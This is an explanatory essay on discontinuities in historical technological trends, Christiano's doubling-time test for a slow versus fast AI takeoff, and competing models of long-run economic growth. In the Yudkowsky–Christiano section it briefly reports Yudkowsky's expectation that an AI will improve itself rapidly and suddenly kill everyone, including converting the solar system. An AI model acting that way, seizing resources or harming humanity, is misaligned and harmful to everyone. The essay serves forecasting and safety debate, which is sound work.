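The record rose through five pyramids to 146.5 metres in about a century. If only the last pyramid had survived, the series would show a single discontinuity equal to nearly 14,000 years of earlier progress. Grace thinks the more basic event was a change in the growth rate that began with Djoser's pyramid. The new rate did not last, since nobody built anything taller for almost four thousand years.

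### The *Great Eastern*

The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in 1858, had nearly six times the tonnage of the Royal Navy's largest battleship. AI Impacts had no long series for ships of all kinds, so it used the navy's biggest ships as a stand-in. That series is fairly dense, with 19 ships between 1637 and 1855. The substitution seems safe because three years before the *Great Eastern*'s launch, the largest ship in the world was only about 4% bigger than the navy's largest.

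AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) gives the *Great Eastern* a discontinuity of 416 years on an exponential trend. This figure corresponds to average growth of 0.43% a year since 1637. Growth was faster in the nineteenth century, so averaging from 1804 would reduce the discontinuity to 214 years.

The researchers also tried a hyperbolic trend, which fits the navy's ships well. HMS *Queen*, launched in 1839, is 41 years ahead of the exponential trend but less than ten years ahead of the hyperbolic one. Against the hyperbolic trend, the *Great Eastern*'s discontinuity falls from 416 years to 11.

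The fall is much less informative than it looks, because the hyperbola reaches infinite tonnage in about 1869, so no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years ahead of it, however large the ship was. The hyperbola also failed to predict later ships, whose tonnage stayed finite. Sempere's *Discontinuous Progress* puts the jump at about 40 years when measured by length, close to the 41 years that other ships took to overtake the 1858 ship. Measuring how long others took to catch up avoids having to choose an earlier trend, but it works only in hindsight.

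### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the clearest case. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* measures an explosive by how many kilograms of TNT it takes to match one kilogram of it. The highest figure rose from about 0.5 for gunpowder in the year 800 to 1.85 in 1942. In 1945 the Fat Man bomb reached about 4,500, a jump equal to roughly 7,000 years of progress on the earlier exponential trend. A linear trend through the same first and last points gives about 3.8 million years, so the exponential estimate is the more conservative of the two.

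The series contains only five explosives before Fat Man, and the researchers admit that they left out many improvements, but they checked that no earlier explosive was better than the one from 1942. Extra records below 1.85 could change the baseline but could not fill the gap between 1.85 and 4,500. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, adds that by 1960 the best explosives were 5 million times as powerful as TNT. Leaving out the 1945 entry would merge the two jumps, though each would be enormous by itself.

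Rough cost estimates, by contrast, show no sudden gain in explosive power per dollar. In 2014 dollars, an additional early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, or about $111,000 with development costs included. A ton of TNT had cost about $10,500 in 1920, though that figure leaves out the rest of the bomb.

The first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919, is another jump that a more detailed record would not smooth out. It put the speed of crossing the ocean 351 years ahead of the earlier trend for ships. Grace explains that planes had been getting faster since 1903 but could not fly far enough to enter the record. Their range improved gradually, and once they could cross the ocean, 16 years of gains in speed entered the record at once. If the Wright brothers' first plane had been able to cross, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

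### Sparse records and robust discontinuities

Ten years and 100 years are fixed thresholds, but how unusual progress must be to reach them depends on the sampling interval. Between two readings, progress has to exceed its normal amount by these factors:

| Time between readings | Moderate discontinuity | Large discontinuity |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 11 times normal | 101 times normal |
| Ten years | 2 times normal | 11 times normal |
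| One century | 1.1 times normal | 2 times normal |

In a record with one reading per century, a century with twice the usual progress is enough for a large discontinuity. The record of book production in Western Europe has readings every 50 or 100 years, and it contains four large discontinuities. The fifteenth century, when printing arrived, is 180 years ahead of the trend, but the ninth century, before the printing press, is 162 years ahead. Grace finds these results unsurprising in a noisy series with such long intervals. She sees a clearer effect of printing in the faster growth that followed, as the doubling time fell from 104 years to 43.

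AI Impacts created the "robust" label for cases like this. A researcher looks at how long, regular and well documented the earlier trend is, and judges whether the new point lies outside any plausible continuation of it. None of the book discontinuities qualifies as robust. Of the 88 substantial discontinuities, 68 do not qualify. The label depends on personal judgement, but Grace would be surprised if more work added or removed more than three robust events.

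Even after a perfectly regular trend, the 115-year discontinuity could consist of five years of steady, fast growth. It therefore helps to report the gap between the last two readings as well, and to calculate how fast progress would have been if the gain had arrived evenly across it:

| Event | Earlier records | Gap | Discontinuity | Pace if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | 3 | 1,350 years | 8,500 years | 7 times the old rate |
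| *Great Eastern* | 19 | 3 years | 416 years | 140 times |
| Fat Man | 5 | 3 years | 6,800 years | 2,300 times |
| Books in the fifteenth century | 9 | 100 years | 180 years | 2.8 times |

Measured in years of earlier progress, the jump at Djoser is far larger than the one at the *Great Eastern*, but the heights alone are also consistent with thirteen centuries of growth at seven times the old rate. The case for a sudden leap depends on archaeologists' view that Djoser was Egypt's earliest colossal stone structure. In the records for the *Great Eastern* and Fat Man, a gradual rise could have lasted at most three years.

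## Testing whether a slow doubling comes before a fast one

Paul Christiano calls an AI takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Unlike measuring a jump in years of earlier progress, this test doesn't require choosing an earlier trend.

The four-year interval has to end before the one-year interval begins. Otherwise almost any growing economy would pass the test, because output that doubles in one year also doubles within any four-year interval that contains that year.

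### Clock time and the order of doublings

An older definition is based on duration. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a takeoff slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if months or years, and fast if minutes to days. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020) gives these definitions and adds that the criteria for whether a takeoff has occurred are usually ambiguous.

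The length of a takeoff depends on when we say it starts. Suppose AI output triples every year until it equals the output of the human economy. If the takeoff starts when AI output is 1% of human output, it lasts about four years. If it starts at one part in a million, it lasts nearly 13 years, although the curve is the same.

Christiano's test avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the doublings. He adds that an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one, and so on. In the general form, every doubling that takes n years must follow a complete doubling that took no more than 4n years. Compressing all of history by a factor of 100 would shrink n and 4n equally, so the result would stay the same. The same compression would move a 150-year transition from slow to moderate on Bostrom's clock.

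The two definitions can therefore give different labels to the same event. If world output doubled in four years and then again in one, Christiano would call the takeoff slow, but Bostrom would call it moderate, because the two doublings together would take five years.

### What passes

For hyperbolic growth, the result depends only on B, the exponent in the equation g = s·y^B. Each doubling takes 1/2^B as long as the one before, because output grows 2^B times as fast at every matching point. An n-year doubling therefore follows one that took 2^B × n years. The growth passes the test if 2^B is no more than 4, so B can be at most 2. The last column of the table gives the total time taken by all the doublings that follow a 25-year doubling, which is roughly the current pace of world output.

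| B | Doubling before a one-year doubling | Result | Time until the equation gives infinite output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | Pass | 60 years |
| 1 | 2 years | Pass | 25 years |
| 2 | 4 years | Just passes | 8.3 years |
| 3 | 8 years | Fail | 3.6 years |

The B of 1/2 that Korotayev uses for world GDP passes the test easily. Even at the limit of B = 2, after a 25-year doubling, growth would take less than a decade to reach doublings too short to measure. A government could find that alarmingly fast even though it counts as slow under the test.

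A sudden switch from 3% to 100% growth a year fails the test because output doubles in the first year after the switch without having doubled in any four-year period before it. At 3%, output grows by less than 13% in four years and takes about 23 years to double.

A smaller sudden switch can pass the test. If growth went overnight from 3% to 12% a year, the time output takes to double would fall from 23 years to about six, just over a quarter as long. The test allows this clear trend break because it only limits how much faster one doubling can be than the fastest before it.

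The general form can also detect jumps that the four-before-one version misses. Suppose output rises by 90% overnight and otherwise grows at 3% a year. Output never doubles within a year, so the four-before-one version doesn't apply. But it doubles in about 1.7 years, and the fastest earlier doubling took 23 years, so it fails the general form.

The ratio of 4 and the use of doublings are both choices. With a ratio of 2, a hyperbola would pass only if B were no more than 1. If the test kept the ratio of 4 but compared tenfold rises instead of doublings, the limit on B would be about 0.6, because each tenfold rise takes 10^B times as long as the next. A test using tenfold rises would need a ratio of 100 to be as strict as one using doublings and a ratio of 4. Christiano's general form doesn't depend on calendar units, but it still requires choosing how large a rise to compare.

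### An AI sector inside a growing economy

A hyperbola describes the whole economy with one equation, but AI might start as a tiny sector that grows much faster than everything else. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, a forum post, argues that AI might hardly affect GDP until it is about to become transformative. Output would then speed up suddenly even though the technology improved gradually.

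Christiano answers with a simple model. If AI is a perfect substitute for human labour, total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year:

| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 |
| 4 | 100 | 200 |
| 5 | 300 | 400 |

Total output first doubles within a year between years 4 and 5. Over the four years before that, it grows by a factor of 1.98, just short of doubling, so this economy fails the test. Christiano points out that the human economy would also have been growing. Ordinary growth of 3% a year would raise the four-year factor to 2.19, and even 0.4% a year would be enough for the economy to pass.

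If AI output grows tenfold each year, ordinary growth cannot make up the difference. The first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only about an eighth of human output, and total output has barely risen by then.

| AI growth per year | AI output when the first one-year doubling begins, as a share of human output | Total growth over the previous four years, no ordinary growth | Total growth over the previous four years, 3% ordinary growth |
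|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | about 200% | 2.85-fold | 3.13-fold |
| 3-fold | about 100% | 1.98-fold | 2.19-fold |
| 4-fold | about 50% | 1.50-fold | 1.67-fold |
| 10-fold | about 12% | 1.13-fold | 1.26-fold |

The boundary is AI output growing just under threefold a year if the human economy stands still, and about 3.2-fold if the human economy grows by 3%. If AI output only doubled each year, total output would never quite double within a year, because the human part would grow more slowly.

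Christiano thought AI's output was already growing more than threefold a year when he wrote the comment. He still gave a fast takeoff only a 40–50% chance, up from 30% when he first proposed the test, because he expected several things to slow the takeoff. The most important may be complementarity, meaning that people and AI produce more together than the total they would produce separately. Capital such as computers and factories would also grow more slowly than the supply of AI workers. And AI's current growth depends partly on rapidly rising investment, which is harder to sustain once companies are spending tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

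An example shows how much complementarity could matter. Suppose humans alone could produce H and AI alone could produce A, but together they produce

(√H + √A)²

If H and A are equal, the combination produces four times as much as either alone. AI then has large effects while its own output is still small, which spreads the acceleration over more years. With no ordinary growth, this economy passes the test if A grows no more than about 5.6-fold a year, compared with just under threefold in the simple sum. If A grows tenfold a year, the economy fails because total output rises by only 52% in the four years before the first one-year doubling.

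The formula is only an illustration, and one commenter on the post thought complementarity would be low enough to ignore. Christiano saw plausible arguments for that view, since full automation has large advantages. But he put perhaps a 30% chance on complementarity from horizon length (how long a task AI can handle) being enough by itself to make the takeoff clearly slow. If AI can do short tasks but not long ones, people who do the long ones become more productive.

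Other factors make a fast takeoff more likely. AI companies might use half of their AI labour to improve AI, whereas only a small minority of people do that work. AI research would then speed up once AI could do the work of millions of people rather than billions, well before AI made up half of the economy. The economic value of adding more AIs might also rise sharply as they become more capable, so output could accelerate even if the underlying technology did not.

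Christiano gave a fast takeoff a 40–50% probability, nearly all of it in scenarios close to the boundary. He put less than 10% on scenarios in which AI skips the intermediate stage almost entirely. A pass or fail can therefore be a poor measure of how suddenly the economy changed. With 3% ordinary growth, an AI sector growing 3.1-fold a year passes and one growing 3.3-fold fails, though few people living through them would notice the difference. Reporting the length of the fastest earlier doubling would be more useful.

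### Past doublings of world output

AI Impacts used the general form to ask whether a fast takeoff would be historically unprecedented. It took estimates of gross world product from Wikipedia, mostly from a dataset by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. For each date, it calculated how long output had taken to double, and then looked for an earlier doubling that took no more than four times as long. Only two periods appeared to fail:

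| Period | Time to double | Earlier doubling needed within | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4000 to 3000 BC | 1,000 years | 4,000 years | No such doubling on record |
| 10,000 to 4000 BC | 6,000 years | 24,000 years | None on record, but the data are sparse |

The Industrial Revolution passes the test because world output had already doubled at a comparable pace in earlier centuries. It therefore counts as a slow takeoff, even though it is the transition that looks most abrupt in century averages.

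The two failures depend heavily on how far apart the readings are. A perfectly smooth hyperbola can fail if the older part of its record is too coarse. Suppose output has B = 1 and really follows this path:

| Date | Output | Time since output was half as high |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BC | 1 | 8,000 years |
| 6000 BC | 2 | 4,000 years |
| 4000 BC | 4 | 2,000 years |
| 3000 BC | 8 | 1,000 years |

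Each doubling takes twice as long as the next, so the path passes the test everywhere. If the 6000 BC reading is missing, the record shows a 1,000-year doubling after 4000 BC, but the shortest earlier interval with at least a doubling is 6,000 years. That is more than four times as long, so the last doubling appears to fail. Estimating the missing value by assuming a constant growth rate between the readings on either side would put the earlier doubling time at 3,000 years, and the path would pass again.

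The real failure between 4000 and 3000 BC could disappear in a similar way. In the estimates AI Impacts used, output doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC. If nearly all of that growth came after 8000 BC, that doubling took about 4,000 years and the later one just passes. If growth began with agriculture around 9000 BC and continued evenly, the earlier doubling took 5,000 years and the later one still fails. The result depends on output around 8000 BC, which nobody knows precisely.

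Sparse records can also hide failures of the test. The doubling between 4000 and 3000 BC took at most 1,000 years, but it might have happened within a single century. Passing the test would then have required an earlier doubling that took 400 years or less.

The older failure has a larger margin. AI Impacts notes that output grew by only $0.6 billion over about 15,000 years near the end of the preceding period, while a doubling would have required growth of $1.8 billion. At that pace, a doubling would have taken 45,000 years, almost twice the 24,000 the test allows. A faster doubling could have gone unrecorded between two readings only if output had also fallen by a large amount. But errors in the output estimates could change the result, since any figure for world output at that time is largely a guess about population.

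The period around 1300 AD is nearly a third failure. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300 but not in the 1,200 years before. The period still passes because the test accepts any complete earlier doubling, and output had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200 AD. Growth looks weaker when measured up to 1300 because output fell between 1100 and 1300.

Accepting any earlier doubling prevents recoveries from disasters from looking like takeoffs, but it also allows a recovery to count as the earlier doubling. Suppose a war halves an economy's output and reconstruction restores it within five years, which is a five-year doubling. A century later, a doubling in 15 months would pass the test because of that recovery, even if growth had been 3% a year in between. One remedy would be to count a doubling only if output stays above its previous peak throughout the rise. Reconstruction would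 then not count, because it only returns output to its earlier level.

The calculations also need checking. According to a May 2020 note on the AI Impacts page, the spreadsheet behind them is "temporarily wrong". The note does not explain the error, and it was still there after the last listed update that September. The two failures are better treated as cases to investigate than as established precedents for a fast takeoff.

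### Output as the yardstick

World output might also be the wrong thing to measure. A new technology usually affects output only after companies have built factories, retrained workers and obtained permits, so AI could become very capable while output stays on trend. An expensive AI might give its owner political or military power years before it was cheap enough to change the world economy. If output later doubled in four years and then in one, the takeoff would count as slow, even though the most important events had already happened.

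If every advance in AI affects the economy exactly five years later, the output curve keeps its shape and moves five years to the right. Output grows more abruptly if the delay shrinks over time. Suppose AI built this year takes five years to affect output, while AI built four years from now takes only one. Both then affect output in the same year, so the effects of four years of steady progress arrive at once.

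In the essay that Yudkowsky responds to in Yudkowsky and Christiano, Christiano accepts that current AI is slow to deploy and that powerful AI will be fast. He expects AI in between to take an intermediate time. That makes it less likely that many advances reach the economy at once, but it may not prevent it. If the deployment delay falls smoothly by one year every year, all the advances made during that period still arrive together.

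Price changes create another difficulty. Suppose people spend $50 of every $100 on goods that AI can produce and $50 on services it cannot. If the goods become ten times cheaper, the same purchases cost $55, so $100 buys 1.8 times as much as before. If the goods become 10,000 times cheaper, $100 still buys only about twice as much. A statistician who kept this basket fixed would therefore measure little difference between the two technologies. Updating the weights to match what people bought could give a different growth rate for the same events.

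Christiano says the answer may depend on how people value output, especially AI research compared with other intellectual work. He thinks some measures will probably show a fast takeoff while other plausible ones show a slow one. He would prefer to use the valuations of "alien accountants" who look at the Earth and calculate the present value of everything on it. He considers a fast takeoff fairly unlikely on that measure, because it would count investments in AI before they had paid off. But nobody can calculate this value, so the measure lacks one of the main attractions of a test based on published output figures.

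A different objection is that a slow takeoff requires too many things to go right. Developers have to build AI that can double the world economy but can't improve itself into a superintelligence. Companies have to adopt it widely, and governments have to let them. Output then has to double before anyone builds a much stronger system. If there were five such conditions, each with an independent 80% chance of being met, the chance of meeting all five would be about 33%.

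That multiplication probably exaggerates the problem, because the conditions are connected. AI that could greatly increase output would give companies a strong reason to adopt it and governments a reason to permit it. The time requirement is harder to avoid. For a four-year doubling to finish before the first one-year doubling began in 2032, it would have to start by 2028, with growth averaging 19% a year. People who expect superintelligence within a few years therefore have good reason to expect what this test counts as a fast takeoff, even if they think AI will improve smoothly until then.

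Yudkowsky rejects the picture more completely. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he mainly expects growth to stay at around 5% a year until an AI suddenly kills everyone, so economists would never record a year of 3,000% growth. He would accept the test if the AI's conversion of the solar system counted as the first one-year doubling, and he is confident that no four-year doubling would come before it.

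Yudkowsky expects regulation to keep output on trend until then. He argues that scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour would make little difference to when people receive it. Christiano answers that AI could still improve many things, including factories, solar panels, robots and mining equipment. Some governments might refuse to allow this, but he thinks it unlikely that they all would. Yudkowsky replies that rich countries already make the same regulatory mistakes with remarkable consistency. For example, they all reject open borders.

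Their deeper disagreement is about self-improvement. Yudkowsky compares it to a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron produces 0.999 others on average, their number falls to about 1/22,000 after 10,000 generations. Raising that average by 0.2%, to 1.001, makes their number grow about 22,000-fold instead.

The doubling time in years depends on how long each generation lasts. If each generation has 1.001 times as many neutrons as the last, the number of neutrons takes 693 generations to double. This is quick in a reactor because a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second. If each generation of AI took a month to build, 693 generations would take 58 years. Yudkowsky's argument therefore requires AI to improve itself in large steps or in very short cycles.

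Christiano doubts that AI self-improvement would start out that fast. If one system could improve itself into a superintelligence in a day, he argues, an earlier system could have done so in a month and would have started first. He expects AI to overtake human researchers when it improves AI about as fast as they do, over roughly a year rather than seconds. He describes research in which the time AI takes to double its abilities falls from 12 months to six and then three. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so output that followed the same pattern would pass the test with B = 1. His argument assumes that someone builds and uses the weaker system, but Yudkowsky thinks the ability to self-improve may appear only once a design crosses a threshold.

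They also discussed an earlier sign that could separate their views. Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky thought this would be hard to achieve, and he wanted to exclude a rebound from a pandemic year. A single year of 10% growth is much easier to reach than four years averaging 19%, so it would show up sooner. But Christiano pointed out that Yudkowsky could win such a bet only if the world ended.

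Kokotajlo (2026), the corresponding author for the AI Impacts check, wrote in April that his group was still adjusting its views on takeoff speeds as evidence came in. The group tentatively planned to publish updates every quarter.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, lean slightly towards a slow takeoff. In April 2025, 221 forecasters gave Christiano's slow case a 57% chance on the question *Will there be a complete 4 year interval in which world output* (2018). The figure was still 57% that October, when 45 forecasters gave a 61% chance to an eight-year doubling coming before a two-year one.

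In October 2025, the site's forecasters put the chance of a four-year doubling of world output before 2050 at 43% (WilliamKiely, 2020, *Will there be a 4 year interval in which world output doubles*). That is lower than the 57% estimate for a slow doubling coming first, even though a slow doubling cannot come first unless it happens. The two estimates are consistent if enough forecasters expect the doublings after 2050, or if they answered the question about order assuming that very fast growth will eventually come. The difference may also reflect different people, since 222 forecasters had answered one question and 92 the other.

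## Long-run economic history: steady acceleration or a few revolutions

The Industrial Revolution passes Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, but most histories present it as one of the two great breaks in economic life, along with the start of farming. Some economists think instead that growth has sped up more or less continuously for thousands of years, because a larger economy grows faster, and that the two revolutions were times when growth was somewhat ahead of this trend. Others divide the past into a few growth modes, such as hunting, farming and industry, each with a roughly constant growth rate. Both views rest on much the same estimates of world population and output.

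### Growth that keeps speeding up

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer offered a reason for growth to keep accelerating. More people have more ideas, and everyone can use an idea once someone has had it. Let P be population and A the level of technology. In the simplest version of the argument, technology improves in proportion to the number of people who might improve it:

growth rate of A = k·P

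Output is A·P^a, where a is below 1 because land is limited and each extra worker adds less than the one before. Kremer assumes that for most of history, extra output fed extra people until income per head fell back to subsistence. Output per head, A·P^(a−1), therefore stays constant, which means that P^(1−a) must rise in step with A. This gives

growth rate of P = k·P/(1 − a)

Doubling the population doubles its growth rate, so growth is hyperbolic, with B = 1. Roodman reports that Kremer fitted a growth equation to population estimates going back a million years and got a B of 1.22, with a standard error of 0.11.

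Roodman's own model describes gross world product, y. In simplified form it is

growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shock

The constant δ stands for steady losses or gains that don't depend on the size of the economy, and σ sets the size of the shocks. With s and B, that makes four free parameters. Kremer's method treats the error in each observation as separate from what happens next. In Roodman's model, a shock changes output, and output affects all later growth, so a lucky early century can make later growth happen sooner. Roodman simulated 20 histories, all starting from the estimated output of 10,000 BC. In one, output becomes infinite by 3000 BC, while in others it is still finite in AD 5000.

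Roodman's preferred estimate of B since 10,000 BC is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, every doubling of output raises the growth rate by 46%. This estimate uses one reading per decade after 1950, and B falls to 0.43 if annual readings are used instead. Roodman suspects that short-run fluctuations cause the difference. An economy that has just risen above its trend tends to grow more slowly as it returns to trend, which weakens the measured link between output and growth.

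Roodman also checked whether earlier growth could have predicted the Industrial Revolution. He fitted the model to the data up to 1700, simulated many paths from there to 1820, and found that actual output was higher than in about 95% of them. Then he added the 1820 figure and repeated the exercise for 1870, and again for 1913. Output in both years was above the 90th percentile of the simulations. If the model were right, three given observations would all be that high only once in a thousand tries. Growth since 1990, by contrast, has been slower than the model predicts. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth probably did break with the past. So when observations are 40 to 120 years apart, the Industrial Revolution can still look abrupt, even compared with the leading model of continuous acceleration.

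### A few growth modes

The economist Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, models world output as a sum of four exponentials:

Y = c1·2^(t/D1) + c2·2^(t/D2) + c3·2^(t/D3) + c4·2^(t/D4)

Each D is a mode's doubling time and each c its size at the starting date, so the model has eight free parameters. Fitted to 54 estimates over two million years, it gives these modes:

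| Mode | Doubling time | Largest mode from |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 |

The average error is 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. A sum of only three exponentials fits visibly worse. Hanson can't find a natural meaning for the 58-year mode and thinks it is there mostly because the change from farming to industry was slower than a sum of two exponentials allows.

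Although each mode has a constant growth rate, the switch from one to the next is gradual. Total output grows at the average of the modes' rates, weighted by their sizes, and the faster mode's share rises along a logistic curve. Its rise from 10% to 90% takes 4.4 years divided by the difference between the two log growth rates. For farming, which grows at about 0.08% a year while hunting hardly grows at all, that is about 5,500 years, from roughly 7400 BC to 2000 BC. The transition was very sudden compared with growth under hunting, when output took 40 times as long to double, but very slow compared with growth under farming, when output could double more than six times in that period.

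Hanson prefers a second version, with three modes and a formula that lets them affect one another:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode and y the new one. When a is 1, the formula is a plain sum, and a higher a makes the switch faster. Hanson's estimate for the arrival of farming is 2.4, which shortens the switch to about 2,400 years. For industry he gets 0.094, which makes the switch last about 430 years. By that estimate, the Industrial Revolution reached its midpoint in 2020. He suggests that farming competed with hunting for land and labour, whereas better farming freed workers for industry.

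This version also has eight free parameters, and its average error is 1.7%. The two versions fit the past almost equally well but give very different forecasts of a further revolution. If the next mode speeds up growth by as much as one of the earlier ones did, the sum of four exponentials gives a doubling time of anywhere from 18 days to four years, while the three-mode version gives 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

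### What the ancient figures can resolve

The farming era is the best place to tell the two views apart. In Hanson's sum, the switch from hunting is mostly over by 2000 BC and the modern economy is still negligible in AD 1300, so the growth rate should be almost constant in between. With a B of 0.55, the growth rate should keep rising. Output in Hanson's sum grows about 13-fold over those 3,300 years, and the table compares it with a hyperbola that starts and ends at the same values. For simplicity, the hyperbola leaves out Roodman's shocks and his constant δ.

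| | Output in AD 1 (2000 BC = 1) | Growth per year, 2000 BC to AD 1 | Growth per year, AD 1 to 1300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson's sum | 4.6 | 0.076% | 0.080% |
| Hyperbola with B = 0.55 | 3.0 | 0.056% | 0.112% |

Growth barely changes in the first history and doubles in the second. With readings at only these three dates, this difference is due entirely to output in AD 1, which differs between the two histories by a factor of 1.5.

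Nobody knows world output in AD 1 precisely. HYDE, a database that climate modellers use, gives an uncertainty of ±25% for world population in 1700, ±75% in AD 1 and ±100% in 10,000 BC. Different authors' population series rarely differ by more than 30%, but Roodman explains that the series are not independent, because authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) looked into the source of Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC. As far as he could tell, they all go back to one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier.

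Estimating output also requires guessing income per head. The economic historian Angus Maddison made estimates for only a few ancient and medieval dates, and Roodman fills the gaps by assuming that income per head rose and fell with population. Roodman's series therefore shows world income per head falling slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think European incomes rose after the Black Death. DeLong's series, which Hanson uses, puts most of the income growth between AD 1 and 1500 before the year 1000, while Maddison's puts all of it after that year.

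Christiano, who discussed the evidence with Garfinkel in the comments, thought the population of AD 1 could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 or more. Such an error changes the growth rate between then and 1500 by ln 1.5/1,500, or about 0.03 percentage points a year. Ancient growth was slow enough for this to matter a great deal:

| Doubling time on record, AD 1 to 1500 | Growth per year | Growth if the population of AD 1 was really 1.5 times as large |
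|---|---|---|
| 500 years | 0.14% | 0.11% |
| 1,000 years | 0.07% | 0.04% |
| 2,000 years | 0.03% | 0.01% |

The same correction would slightly raise growth before AD 1, so one wrong number can create or remove an acceleration. It also suggests that Hanson's model, with its average error of 1.8%, matches the estimates far more closely than the estimates match the real past.

Roodman tested how much such errors affect his result. Lowering all his figures in line with HYDE's uncertainty reduced B to 0.49, and raising them all increased it to 0.62. This is reassuring about errors that run in one direction, but the test doesn't cover an error in the AD 1 figure alone, which would push the growth rates before and after that date in opposite directions.

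Garfinkel also fitted an equation like Kremer's to the population data up to 1700 and got an exponent, B, between about −0.2 and 0.5. If population grew 13-fold, a B of −0.2 would mean that its growth rate fell by 40%, while 0.5 would mean that it more than tripled. These data therefore can't show whether growth slowed down, stayed level or sped up before 1700, but they do count against Kremer's B of 1. Roodman replied that any B above 0 still leads to infinity, so rejecting 1 leaves most of the hyperbolic view intact.

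Garfinkel's result depends on how he weights each interval. When he weighted growth rates by the length of time they covered, the exponent was clearly above zero for most of the series. But this came mainly from a single interval, 10,000 to 5000 BC. Without it, the exponent was not clearly positive until around the Industrial Revolution. Including the modern data makes the exponent positive, but it would also be positive for an economy whose growth jumped once, from zero before 1700 to 2% a year afterwards.

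### The argument between Garfinkel and Christiano

Garfinkel leans towards a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution, without much confidence. Christiano agreed that the data for AD 1 to 1500 are poor, but he thought that discarding them should return people to whichever view was more plausible beforehand, which for him was continuous but irregular acceleration. He found three separate exponentials less plausible because they need more parameters, and any particular set of values for them is less likely to be right. He also suspected that people take the three-exponential model seriously only because they have grown up hearing about two revolutions. If that folk history is unreliable, it shouldn't count in the model's favour.

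The Bayesian information criterion, a common statistical rule, gives a rough penalty for extra parameters. To score as well as a simpler model, a more complicated one has to make the data √n times as probable for each extra parameter, where n is the number of observations. Hanson's model has nine parameters and Roodman's has four, counting the size of the errors as a parameter. Hanson's model would therefore need to make the data about 21,000 times as probable as Roodman's does if there were 54 independent observations, or about 300 times if there were ten. The smaller penalty may be more accurate, since many of the ancient figures are copies or interpolations. Another participant in the discussion found the parameter count only mildly persuasive, because knowledge of how similar systems behave could outweigh it.

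Garfinkel bases his view mainly on how much hunter-gatherer, farming and industrial economies differed. Nomadic hunter-gatherers couldn't accumulate much capital. Farming societies got nearly all their energy from plants, which they burned, ate or fed to animals. Organised research played almost no part in growth before industrialisation. He lists seven such differences between farming and industrial economies.

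Christiano thought that a long list of factors weakened the case for a sudden change, because if seven things affect growth and each changes at its own time, growth rises gradually. Garfinkel answered that historians believe the changes came within a few centuries of one another, whether or not anyone can explain why. He added that some of them probably caused others, as in the economic historian Robert Allen's account. There, expanding trade raised English wages, high wages and cheap coal made it profitable to invent machines that saved labour, and the resulting growth then sustained itself. This explains why several changes might come together. But in the same account growth had already picked up before the tipping point, and Christiano said this earlier acceleration was mostly what he wanted to predict.

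Christiano and Garfinkel also disagreed about how to look for acceleration. Christiano thought a regression on annual growth rates gives noise too much influence, and preferred to compare points as far apart as possible, or averages over a whole doubling of output. Garfinkel replied that one fast millennium might be a fluke, and that a regression is the way to find out. Both methods have drawbacks when the data are this poor. Widely spaced points reduce the effect of errors in the level, but they leave only two or three growth rates to compare.

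Christiano offered a quick check. Suppose population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700. If it had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have increased by a factor of 5^(10,000/1,700), or about 13,000. Starting from four million people, the world would have had more than 50 billion by AD 1, so growth must have been slower before then. He acknowledged that the check is sensitive to the estimate of population in AD 1. If population only doubled between AD 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a 100-fold increase over the previous 10,000 years, which is much more believable.

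The check rules out a single growth rate since 10,000 BC, but Hanson's model doesn't have one. In the model, farming becomes the largest mode only around 4700 BC, and output grows about 45-fold between 10,000 BC and AD 1. The 13,000-fold figure is therefore evidence against the view that the farming growth rate applied from 10,000 BC, but it is little evidence that growth sped up within the farming era.

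Christiano was more willing to accept a break at the start of farming. Total food is the food people find plus the food they make, and growth could change quickly once the food they make became a large part of the total. This is essentially Hanson's sum. Even so, Christiano suspected that the agricultural revolution seems simple only because it is so long ago that we ignore almost all the details.

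Archaeologists estimate how regional populations changed by counting radiocarbon-dated remains. In most of the studies Garfinkel read, population rises in a concentrated burst, often attributed to the start of intensive farming, and then levels off or falls. Christiano pointed out that the bursts came at different times and had different proposed triggers. When he tried fitting curves to simulated histories with random but continuous acceleration, individual runs showed much the same pattern. He also doubted that counts of remains can track population while people are changing how they live and what they make. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that these data are useless for the question.

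The data are better after 1500, and Christiano thought they clearly favoured continuous acceleration. Three exponentials fit this period badly, so Hanson had to add a fourth. Garfinkel saw no reason for a transition lasting a few centuries to look like a sum of exponentials. He added that potatoes and maize from the Americas gave the rest of the world a large one-off boost in this period, which makes the underlying trend harder to see.

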